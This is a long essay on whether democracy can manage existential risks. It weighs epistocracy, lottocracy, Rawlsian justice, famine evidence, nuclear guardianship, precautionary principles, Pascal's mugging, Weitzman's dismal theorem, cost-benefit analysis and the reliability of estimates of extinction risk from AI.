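Porter and Gibbons are more interested in epistocracy and lottocracy than in despotism, which they do not advocate. Epistocracy gives more political power to those judged better informed, and lottocracy chooses decision-makers by lot instead of by election. For epistocracy they cite the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016), which lists several possible versions, and Daniel Bell's *The China Model* (2015), which defends political meritocracy. An epistocracy might reduce the influence of ignorant voters, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test, or change how a country selects its leaders.

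The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes lottocracy, which would choose officials by lot instead of electing them. Porter and Gibbons report that one of his main complaints about elections is capture, meaning that powerful interests gain influence over elected officials and use it at the public's expense. People chosen by lot have no campaign to fund and no re-election to worry about. In the Nairobi Law Monthly, Krznaric describes a similar idea from the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki. Suzuki would replace Canada's elected politicians with randomly selected citizens who have no party affiliation and serve for six years.

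Epistocracy and lottocracy would address different problems, and neither would give any power to people not yet born. If an epistocracy held elections, its politicians would still be thinking about the next one, and a voter can know a great deal about politics without caring what happens in fifty years. A lottocracy would remove the electoral motive, but its members would start out knowing no more than the average voter. They would have a much better reason to learn, though, because a single vote often matters in an assembly of 150 but almost never in an electorate of 10 million. Voters could not punish them at the polls for neglecting a danger or for spending money on one.

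The two proposals also differ in how they treat political equality. An epistocracy deliberately gives some citizens less power than others. A lottocracy ends voting for representatives but gives everyone the same chance of serving. Porter and Gibbons count both as departures from democracy because they define it by equal and universal suffrage. But someone could accept every complaint about elections and still insist that all citizens have an equal share of power. A milder proposal, which keeps the elected parliament and adds an assembly chosen by lot, doesn't depart from democracy.

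### What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Many people would reject these systems as unjust, however well they worked. Porter and Gibbons respond by drawing on John Rawls, the most influential modern defender of the view that justice requires democracy. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, including whether they were rich or poor, male or female, talented or not. This "veil of ignorance" is meant to remove bias, such as the kind that leads investment bankers and social workers to disagree about the fair rate of tax (New Statesman, 2025). Rawls argued that people in this "original position" would insist on equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which means one vote per person and equal access to public office.

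Behind the veil, the parties know general facts, such as what a nuclear war could do and how voters and politicians tend to behave. They do not know personal facts, including which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have risked its survival, so the parties will want principles that do not hinder efforts to reduce existential risk. They also know that democracy has the three pathologies and that some other liberal system might suffer from them less. It is therefore doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk, which gives the parties some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

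Rawls allowed exceptions to equal liberty only if the people left with less of a liberty benefit from the arrangement and could accept it in return for better protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons think that an unequal vote could pass this test. If the system makes extinction less likely, a citizen whose vote counts for less gains better protection for her life, on which all her other liberties depend. They also note that Rawls put meeting basic needs ahead of the liberties.

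### The injured colt

Instead of requiring societies to be democratic, Porter and Gibbons recommend "political experimentalism", a policy of letting societies try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. They explain it with a story about Forrest, who wants to bet on several horse races of different lengths and kinds but has no time to study the horses. He sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in even worse shape, but he has no particular reason to think so. He therefore has reason to doubt that the colt will win all the races, or any of them.

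Democracies face different existential risks in different circumstances, and their performance has to be judged across all of them. Human societies have tried only a small fraction of the possible political systems, so we don't know how most of the alternatives would perform.

Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which system would do best, and they allow that it might be democracy. They say the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, but not that this reason outweighs all the others. In particular, they leave aside Rawls's argument that an equal vote supports citizens' self-respect. They also rule out what Rawls called "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government". An acceptable alternative would have to keep everything in Rawls's principles except the equal vote, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and any political inequality would have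 to benefit everyone. A one-party state that jails dissidents would certainly fail these conditions, and Rees's despot probably would too.

### Wise crowds and better democracies

Defenders of epistemic democracy think that voters can be collectively wise even if most of them know little. Some rely on the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter decides independently and is more likely than not to choose correctly. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74 per cent of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each voter's chance is 49 per cent, the majority in the larger group is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Porter and Gibbons think that most voters probably have a less than even chance of choosing correctly on many important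 issues, including existential risk. Voters also influence one another, and the ballot usually has no option that addresses existential risk.

Some also claim that large, diverse groups can outperform small groups of experts. They do so only when their members are competent enough, and Porter and Gibbons doubt that electorates are. Others point out that voters can rely on a party or newspaper they trust. Skeptics reply that finding a reliable source takes effort too, and that people often choose sources that entertain them or agree with them. This objection seems too pessimistic in general, since finding out that most scientists take a danger seriously is much easier than understanding the science. The objection is more convincing where the experts disagree.

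A more practical objection is that democracies are richer than other states and less prone to famine, and may handle climate change better. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that existing democracies outperform existing autocracies. They suggest that liberal institutions may deserve more of the credit than voting, and that outperforming dictatorships doesn't prove democracy better than untried liberal alternatives. That is logically correct, but it means comparing a system with a long record, including all its failures, with systems that have had no chance to fail.

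Porter and Gibbons are equally doubtful that democracy can be fixed from within. Proposals include constitutional protection for future generations, an ombudsman to enforce it, reserved seats for young politicians, extra weight for young people's votes, and chambers chosen by lot. Some of these might make governments look further ahead, but Porter and Gibbons fear that the result could be "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They add that youth quotas and weighted votes break the rule of equal political liberty, so people who support those reforms have in effect accepted that the rule can be broken. This is a good reply to anyone who wants both the reforms and the rule. They also ask whether a reformed democracy would always minimise existential risk, but this test is harder to accept because no system could pass it.

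### How much the doubt supports

As Porter and Gibbons say, it is doubtful whether any system of government always minimises existential risk. A person can accept this and still think that democracy is the best choice for every country that now has it, just as a doctor can doubt that a drug is the best one for every patient and still be right to prescribe it first.

Porter and Gibbons can fairly answer that they are arguing only against the requirement that every just society be democratic. That requirement forbids all the alternatives at once, so a few likely exceptions would count against it. But how much they count depends on how likely it is that a better liberal alternative exists, how likely a society is to find it and keep it liberal, and how bad the failures would be. Porter and Gibbons argue only that a better alternative is possible, and they do not estimate the other quantities.

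The same reasoning would apply to other liberties. Free speech probably does not always minimise existential risk, since somebody could publish instructions for making a deadly virus. Porter and Gibbons accept that other parts of Rawls's principles might have to go if they turned out to hinder protection. But those parts are supposed to keep their alternatives from becoming autocracies. If each of them can be given up for the same reason, the safeguard is much weaker than it first appears.

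Experimentalism also faces the problem that nobody can learn about existential risk by trial and error. If one world had a political system that allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a separate world had one that allowed 0.2 per cent, the second system would be twice as dangerous. Yet there is an 86 per cent chance that both worlds would survive the first fifty years, and an observer would see no difference. Comparing countries on Earth is harder still, because if one country's government causes human extinction, people in the best-governed countries die too. Experimenters would have only indirect evidence, such as how each system handled floods or epidemics.

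Forrest can also choose a different horse after losing his bet, whereas citizens who give up their equal vote lose the ordinary means of getting it back. *The Semi-Future Democracy* treats limited terms of office as a necessary feature of democracy, and describes how the ancient Greek city of Dreros thought such limits important enough to carve in stone. Short terms may well encourage politicians to think about the next election, but they also allow a country to end a failed experiment.

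Porter and Gibbons don't specify how large or long their experiments should be, or at what level of government they should take place. A city that chose its council by lot for ten years, with a fixed date for returning to elections, would risk very little and might show something about how such councils plan. Their argument is much more persuasive for experiments like that than for replacing a national democracy.

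## The view that democracies are the safer system

Porter and Gibbons suggest that everyone might be safer if some citizens had less power over these decisions. Defenders of democracy reply that unaccountable rulers are themselves a danger. They accept that elected governments can be short-sighted, but think these governments hear about their mistakes sooner and can change course more easily.

### Famine and bad news

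The best-known evidence that democracies are safer comes from famines. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, and the government kept the policies that caused it in place for three years. China had no opposition parties in parliament, no free press and no multiparty elections through which anyone could challenge those policies. India's last famine was in 1943, under British rule.

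Rulers do not go hungry in a famine. If they also face no elections and no public criticism, they lose very little by letting people starve. In a democracy, newspapers report the hunger, the opposition blames the government, and ministers who want to keep their jobs have to respond. They can usually prevent deaths fairly easily, because famines mostly kill people who cannot afford food, and the state can give those people an income through temporary public jobs. A free press also informs the government, which might otherwise hear only what local officials want it to hear.

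Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, disputes even the claim about famine, citing the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. Even if Sen is right about famine, it is doubtful how far his argument extends to a danger that has not hurt anyone yet. He describes governments responding to "acute suffering", and he says famines are "easy to prevent". A pandemic that hasn't started has no victims for reporters to interview, and preventing it may be expensive. In his *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture* (1997), Sen extended the argument to economic and social disasters in general, but he described democracy as protecting people when things have already gone wrong.

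Elections may also give rulers less additional motive to prevent human extinction than to prevent famine. A ruler can eat well throughout a famine but would die in an extinction, so even a dictator has some reason to prevent one, at least if it might happen in his lifetime.

The flow of information is more promising, because it can help before anyone is harmed. Before a virus escapes, a journalist can reveal that a laboratory is ignoring its safety rules, and a scientist can publish an unwelcome forecast without going to prison. But someone still has to act on the information, and a government will face little pressure to do so if voters find the risk too speculative to care about.

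Sen also thinks that public discussion shapes what people want. By the late 1990s, the Indian state of Kerala had reached a fertility rate of 1.7 children per woman without coercion, lower than China's 1.9. Sen gives much of the credit to literacy and to public debate about the harm that high fertility did, especially to young women. The Kerala example is closer than the famine example to Bostrom's hope that explanation could build support for action. But families in Kerala could see in their own lives the effects of having many children, and nobody has that kind of experience of an engineered pandemic.

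### Who decides which risks matter

A government that wants to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to rely on the people who study it. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that these people are too few and too unlike everyone else to judge the risks for humanity. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its funding. Its ideas have nevertheless reached British ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

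Cremer and Kemp find a "techno-utopian" outlook in the field that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond the human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible to exist, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that the best choice in at least some situations is the one with the best effects on the distant future. In 2013, Bostrom classed a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree.

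These values can affect policy. If the future could contain an astronomical number of people, then even a tiny reduction in existential risk can count for more than saving a billion lives today. Cremer and Kemp think that a diverse group of ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to accept that trade. The same values can also narrow the range of remedies, because someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe will be reluctant to recommend banning a technology. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord ranks artificial intelligence as the largest risk of the next hundred years but recommends research to make it safe instead of delaying or stopping it.

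Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy causes harm of its own. One form is what they call the Stomp Reflex, in which governments react to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions underpin much of the country's present surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch.

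The American examples are awkward for their case, because the United States was a democracy throughout. Voters did not prevent either change.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, to state their moral assumptions openly, and to adopt better methods from climate science and disaster research. They would also recruit a more varied group of researchers. They propose that deliberative assemblies examine policy recommendations, which a wider group of ordinary citizens would then have to approve.

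They expect this to produce better decisions as well as fairer ones, although Porter and Gibbons's doubts about voters' competence apply here too. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, suggest a possible reply. The long-term future is so hard to predict that experts may be little better at it than anyone else, in which case consulting more people would sacrifice little expertise. It might not improve decisions much either, because a large group of people who are all guessing is not especially likely to be right.

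Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a fail-safe. They think voters are unlikely to tolerate the risk of a global catastrophe "if they know they themselves could be affected". But Bostrom worried that voters would not know this, or would not believe it, until too late. Democracy is useful against overreaction because voters can veto a surveillance scheme that politicians propose, but voters cannot demand protection from a danger they have never heard of. Cremer and Kemp do have some evidence that people become more willing to act once they examine a problem closely, such as the ambitious recommendations that citizens' assemblies have made on climate change. Many experts also complain that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops, which shows that people can fear harms they have not seen.

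### Dahl on the guardians of the bomb

With nuclear weapons, a small group has made decisions about everyone's survival. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) used this case to test the idea of guardianship, or rule by a qualified minority, which goes back to Plato. Guardians would need to know what is good for the community and how to bring it about, and have the virtue to pursue it instead of their own interests. Nuclear strategy seems ideal for guardianship because few subjects are as complex and none has higher stakes.

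Dahl answers that the central decisions are moral ones, such as whether the United States should have destroyed Soviet cities in return if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities. Knowing how missiles work does not help anyone decide that, and Dahl suspects that working with such weapons may even dull a person's moral sense.

The experts also made mistakes on technical matters. The United States put several independently targeted warheads on each missile and, as critics had predicted, the Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. An officer once responsible for the briefcase containing the president's nuclear launch codes wrote that no president he knew of had kept up with its changing contents, and that no president could open it.

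Even with perfect technical knowledge, a country would still have to choose which risks to accept. Dahl compares a strategy that makes nuclear war unlikely, but would kill almost every American if war came, with one that makes war more likely but would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chances of war are 5 per cent and 20 per cent. The expected loss is the same under both strategies, about one American in twenty. Experts might be able to supply the percentages, although Dahl thinks they can usually only guess. They have no special authority on whether a country should accept four times the chance of war so that most of its people would survive it.

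Dahl does not object to voters delegating a decision to experts, provided they can take it back. But he argues that citizens who know too little even to set the terms of the delegation have "alienated" their authority and live under "a de facto regime of guardianship" behind the outward forms of democracy. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* quotes this passage from his book. Dahl thought Americans had alienated their authority over nuclear weapons in this way. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had already written that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. More recently, van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concluded that no set of ideas about nuclear strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

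If so, the nuclear record is ambiguous. It shows that guardians make alarming mistakes, but also that a democracy can hand them its most important decisions and keep holding elections. Voters deserve little of the credit for the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's case against guardianship because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but Dahl also makes the practical objection that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify and train such people, or to remove the ones who turn out badly. This problem is serious for a ruling elite, but much less serious for a lottocracy with short terms.

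### When protection becomes tyranny

Bad guardians could become impossible to remove if they also controlled the kind of surveillance system that Bostrom described in 2019. A system meant to prevent existential catastrophes could then cause one, because a permanent world tyranny would also count as an existential catastrophe.

Every past dictator has eventually died or lost power. According to Barrett and Schmidt, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that technologies such as AI surveillance and life extension might let future dictators stay in power far longer. A world government would also have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

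Critics of Bostrom's proposal add that a government powerful enough to prevent catastrophes might not use its power to do so. It would first have to stay in power, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would probably keep nuclear weapons and run a very powerful AI to watch everybody, both among the technologies it was supposed to guard against. If a narrow group captured it, no other state could resist.

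Supporters of this view also argue that free societies are better at inventing defences. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would reduce the danger from engineered viruses without anyone having to watch every laboratory. But a virus might spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine.

These objections are powerful against universal surveillance but much weaker against narrow powers. A law that makes companies check who is ordering synthetic DNA does little to help a government oppress people. Even for broader powers, tyranny is a risk to weigh against other risks. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if extinction and permanent tyranny were equally bad, a surveillance system that reduced the chance of extinction this century from 10 per cent to 4 per cent would be worth a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny but not an 8 per cent chance.

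Barrett and Schmidt also discuss the political theorist Ross Mittiga's argument that a sufficiently grave emergency, possibly including climate change, can legitimise government actions that would normally be authoritarian. They reply that a government in a perpetual state of emergency should worry anyone who cares about the long-term future. This is a particular problem for existential risks from technology, because the emergency has no obvious end. Elections alone are not enough protection, because an elected government can use emergency powers to destroy democracy, as Cremer and Kemp note of Weimar Germany.

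### Correcting mistakes and learning complacency

Dahl thought that a people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. The political theorist David Runciman (2013), in *The Confidence Trap*, agrees up to a point. Following Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of nineteenth-century America, he argues that democracies make more mistakes than other systems but also correct more of them. Their faults are visible every day, while their main strength, adaptability, shows only over many years.

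The First World War is one of Runciman's examples. In early 1918, many people in the democracies feared that Woodrow Wilson, who had to please voters, was no match for the German general Erich Ludendorff, who didn't. Runciman argues that the democracies won because they could abandon failing policies and try autocratic methods temporarily, whereas Germany's military rulers could not admit their errors. He concedes that this account is "slightly cartoonish".

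The democracies then wasted their victory, and Runciman finds a similar pattern in later crises up to the financial crash of 2008. Each time, people hope the emergency will finally force the country to face its problems. Instead the country muddles through, and people become a little more confident that it will survive the next crisis too. Chronicles quotes Runciman as saying of democracies that "because they are adaptable, they build up long-term problems". At an event in the Institute for Government's *Big Thinkers* series, he said that because democracies had muddled through both real and exaggerated crises, few people asked which were which.

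The selection effect is a reason to distrust this confidence. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Runciman's examples, had ended in all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it as a failure of democracy.

The ability to correct mistakes also doesn't help when the first one is fatal. Suppose that a democracy makes ten serious mistakes in a decade and corrects each after a year, while a dictatorship makes four and corrects each after five years. The democracy has ten years of bad policy in total and the dictatorship has twenty. But if one serious mistake in a thousand kills everyone immediately, the democracy has a 1 per cent chance of extinction per decade, compared with 0.4 per cent for the dictatorship, because it makes more mistakes.

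Many dangerous mistakes, such as a lax rule on laboratory safety, add to the risk for as long as they stay in force. If every year of bad policy carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the total risk is about 1 per cent for a democracy that takes 10 years to correct it and 2 per cent for a dictatorship that takes 20. Quick correction therefore makes a large difference, but it depends on somebody noticing that the rule is lax before a virus escapes, and on a complacent public caring enough to change it.

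Runciman took up existential risk in a later book, *How Democracy Ends*. According to *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a reader's summary, he quotes Bostrom's sentence about visible demonstrations and argues that democracy "cannot control existential risk". He still prefers it to authoritarianism and epistocracy because its randomness and constant change make it harder for a bad regime to become permanent. That is a good reason to keep democracy if permanent tyranny is one of the main dangers, but someone who thought extinction much more likely could accept his argument and still want a different system.

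## Precaution against unlikely catastrophes, and the case for waiting

Bostrom, Jonas, and Porter and Gibbons all assume that governments ought to act against existential risks before the harm is visible, though they disagree about which governments would manage it. But acting early costs money and sometimes restricts freedom, and forecasts of disaster are often wrong. A democracy that waits for better evidence may be short-sighted or sensible.

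### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a danger. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes versions that differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions even where nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

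A government that follows the Rio wording still has to ask whether a measure is worth its cost. One that follows the Wingspread wording would hold up a new technology until its developers had shown it was safe, which is hard when the danger is speculative.

Bostrom accepts only the weak form of the precautionary principle. In a note to his 2002 paper, he says its core wisdom is to act on the best current estimate of a risk, even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible. He thinks stronger versions, such as those about the burden of proof, easily become too simplistic. So if the best estimate of a danger is 1 per cent, a government should act on that figure, without rounding it down to zero because nobody has proved the danger or treating disaster as certain because the stakes are high.

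Bostrom also rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Humanity can never rule out extinction, since a bubble of vacuum decay from a distant galaxy could already be on its way. The worst outcome is therefore the same whatever anyone does, so a strict follower of maximin would do whatever is best if the world is about to end, which Bostrom says means partying.

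Bostrom instead proposes "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule is more demanding than his note suggests, because it doesn't weigh what is given up. Someone who took it literally would sacrifice any amount of ordinary welfare for the slightest reduction in existential risk. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb and accepts that other moral goals matter.

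Sunstein objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic or provide the means to stop one. A regulator who demands proof of safety before allowing the research should, by the same rule, demand proof that a ban is safe.

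Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. They also tend to ignore probabilities and the side effects of regulation. If he is right, a public that believes in strong precaution will apply it mostly to dangers it already fears. It could regulate genetically modified crops strictly and still neglect a danger nobody has pictured. Even a highly precautionary democracy might therefore have the problem Bostrom described.

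The objection is decisive against a universal rule but weaker against a rule for one kind of activity. A legislature can require drug companies to prove their products are safe, knowing that some patients will die waiting for a cure. When it does, it has already weighed the risks on both sides and decided which mistake is worse.

Sunstein himself later defended two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a government could fund the early stages of a vaccine without ordering any doses. When the outcome could be catastrophic, he thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense.

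These principles are much more sensible, but a precaution against one catastrophe can still cause another. Wiener gives examples in a 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, by the American judge Richard Posner. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A tax on greenhouse gases could push countries towards an energy source that carries a small risk of catastrophe.

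### Small chances of enormous losses

An obvious alternative is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so any harm with a probability above zero can justify a precaution if the harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying. But if you give his story more than a one in a trillion chance, the expected loss is more than one life, which seems worse than losing a wallet. If you think the chance is even smaller, he can threaten more people.

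In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, the legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) points out that a policymaker could be mugged in much the same way, since anyone could stop a particle accelerator by suggesting that it might destroy the world. But he also shows why it is hard to simply ignore tiny probabilities. Suppose, to adapt his argument, that you can save a million lives for certain. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten million seems better, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. If each step multiplies the lives by ten and the chance by 0.99, the chance after 2,000 steps is about two in a billion. Anyone who refuses the final offer has to explain which step made the offer worse.

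One reply is that bigger claims deserve less belief. If you think the chance that the stranger can kill N people is 1/N², the expected number of deaths is 1/N, which falls as he threatens more people. Phillips-Robins notes that a similar discount can apply to estimates of a policy's benefits, because a claim that a small programme will save billions of lives suggests a mistake. This reply works well against strangers who claim magic powers, but it is less convincing for nuclear war, because the weapons exist and people understand how they kill.

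The argument also has a limit if a government counts only people alive now. There are about eight billion of them, so a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. The stakes become practically unlimited only when the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future. A government can therefore take extinction seriously without acting on every tiny chance of it, as long as it doesn't base its decisions on astronomical numbers of possible future people.

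### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that something like Pascal's mugging can arise in standard economics. Economists usually assume that money is worth more to people who have less of it. In a common model, an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, people who have lost nine-tenths of their consumption value an extra dollar a hundred times as much as before. As c approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows without limit.

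The expected loss is then finite only if the probability falls fast enough as the outcomes get worse. Suppose that each step towards disaster makes the loss three times as large. If each step is also ten times less likely than the one before, the contributions to the expected loss are 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and so on, which add up to about 0.43. If each step is only half as likely as the one before, the contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and preferences, the expected loss from climate change is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost all its income to avoid it.

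Weitzman worried that nobody knows the shape of the tail. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 5 per cent chance of warming the world by more than 5°C. If the possible outcomes follow a normal bell curve, there is little chance of warming above about 6°C. If the tail is fat, the chance of more than 10°C is above 1 per cent. The two curves give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes, so it is difficult to tell from the data which is right, but they have very different implications for policy.

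According to Matthew Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, another climate economist, William Nordhaus, replied that such a catastrophe would require a combination of an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and scientists and governments who were improbably complacent about the signs of danger. The point about complacency assumes that there will be signs and that people can still act when they see them. That is plausible for much of climate change, though less so if the ice sheets respond as slowly as Liski and Salanié suggest. It does not hold for vacuum decay, which would give no warning.

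A literally infinite loss would also make the theorem useless for choosing a policy. Burning more fossil fuel might cause a catastrophe, but so might burning less, if it led to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so both policies would have the same expected loss. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only a very large loss. In that case the probabilities matter, and cutting emissions is safer because scientists have good reasons to think high concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than low ones.

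Weitzman's argument still holds as a point about insurance. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. In Rendall's version of the example, you think there is a 60 per cent chance that the optimistic adviser is right and a 40 per cent chance that the other is. The insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you relied only on the optimist's estimate, the expected benefit would be $50 and you would refuse the insurance. If you weight each estimate by how likely you think it is to be right, the expected benefit is $230, so you should buy it. Likewise, a government can have good reason to prepare for a danger that it thinks will probably never arrive.

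### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis, in which a government puts a money value on the lives and property that a policy would save, can justify a good deal of prevention without assuming an infinite loss or relying on a special principle. In *Catastrophe*, Posner used it to argue for better asteroid detection, taxes on greenhouse gases and stronger defences against bioterrorism. For the sake of argument, he valued a human life at only $50,000 and assumed that extinction would mean the loss of six billion people then living and six billion in the future, for a total of $600 trillion. A one in a million chance of extinction would then have an expected loss of $600 million.

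Wiener describes many of Posner's figures as crude stabs, but adds that Posner weakens his own case for precaution by setting the value of a life too low. American agencies were using about $7 million per life to assess health regulations. At that value, the deaths of the six billion people then alive would have cost $42 quadrillion, seventy times Posner's total.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who work on the ethics of catastrophic risk, go further and claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even if it ignored future generations. That would strengthen the objection to Jonas that living voters already have selfish reasons to want protection. A rough calculation shows why the claim is plausible. If the United States could cut the chance of a disaster that would kill all of its roughly 330 million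 people by 1 in 1,000, it would save 330,000 lives on average. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $2.3 trillion to people alive today. It is hard to know, however, whether any particular programme would reduce the risk by that much.

Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle for a more practical reason. A regulator worried about pandemics cannot find a policy that rules out the worst case, so maximin gives no guidance. Under a looser version of the principle, the regulator might have to do something, but would not know which measure to choose or how much to spend. Some people would apply precaution only to dangers above a certain probability, but officials would then need probabilities to set the threshold. A 0.001 per cent risk might be too high for a laboratory handling a new virus, even though a 0.01 per cent risk might be acceptable for a nuclear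 power plant.

He proposed in 2022 that the White House should instruct American agencies to include catastrophic risks in their analyses. When the result depends heavily on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to give a convincing explanation in words. This is a sensible check, but it relies on officials' sense of what is convincing, and a danger that nobody has experienced may fail the test for the psychological reasons Wiener describes.

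Cost-benefit analysis has one political advantage, which is that an agency required to count expected losses can act on a danger most voters have never heard of. But officials can also leave risks out of the analysis. Phillips-Robins found that some of the models behind the government's estimate of climate damage ignored extreme outcomes, and that no public regulatory analysis had put a value on reducing the risk of a pandemic.

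### Can anyone know the probabilities?

All these calculations depend on the probability of the catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of extinction from artificial intelligence that is reliable enough for governments to use.

They consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers have a physical model of asteroid impacts as well as a record of small ones, but no reliable theory covers the main uncertainties about AI, which are future inventions and how governments will respond to them. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long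 forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the other forecasters' estimates. The participants were paid to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

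A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that they are right about unlikely catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports anything below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing the difference in their scores, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred and still have an excellent score. Forecasters also have a reason to guess high, because missing a rare event can ruin their score.

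They suspect that selection also pushes the estimates up, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. This may be true, but it doesn't show how large the error is. People who build a technology for a living also have reasons to play down its dangers.

Phillips-Robins gives the standard reply to this kind of scepticism. A person waiting to cross a road can refuse to state the probability of an accident, but must still either cross or stay put. Similarly, a government must either restrict a technology or allow it, and each choice makes sense only on some view of how likely the danger is. If the government refuses to state a probability, that view stays hidden and nobody can criticise it.

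The insurance example suggests a further reply, which is that a government can have reason to act even if it gives the experts little weight. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 0.5 per cent. The median forecaster's 0.38 per cent would be too low to justify it, while the median expert's 3 per cent would easily be enough. If the government gives the experts a weight of only 5 per cent and the other forecasters 95 per cent, the average is 0.51 per cent, and it should act.

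But this also best illustrates what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. When a few high estimates can decide the result, anyone with an alarming number has great influence over policy, even if the number has no basis. The government needs a way to decide which estimates deserve any weight. It is better to judge an estimate by the explanation of how the disaster would happen, which other experts can examine and criticise, than by the forecaster's record on elections. Such an explanation will not produce a precise probability, but it may be enough to separate a serious danger from an invented one.

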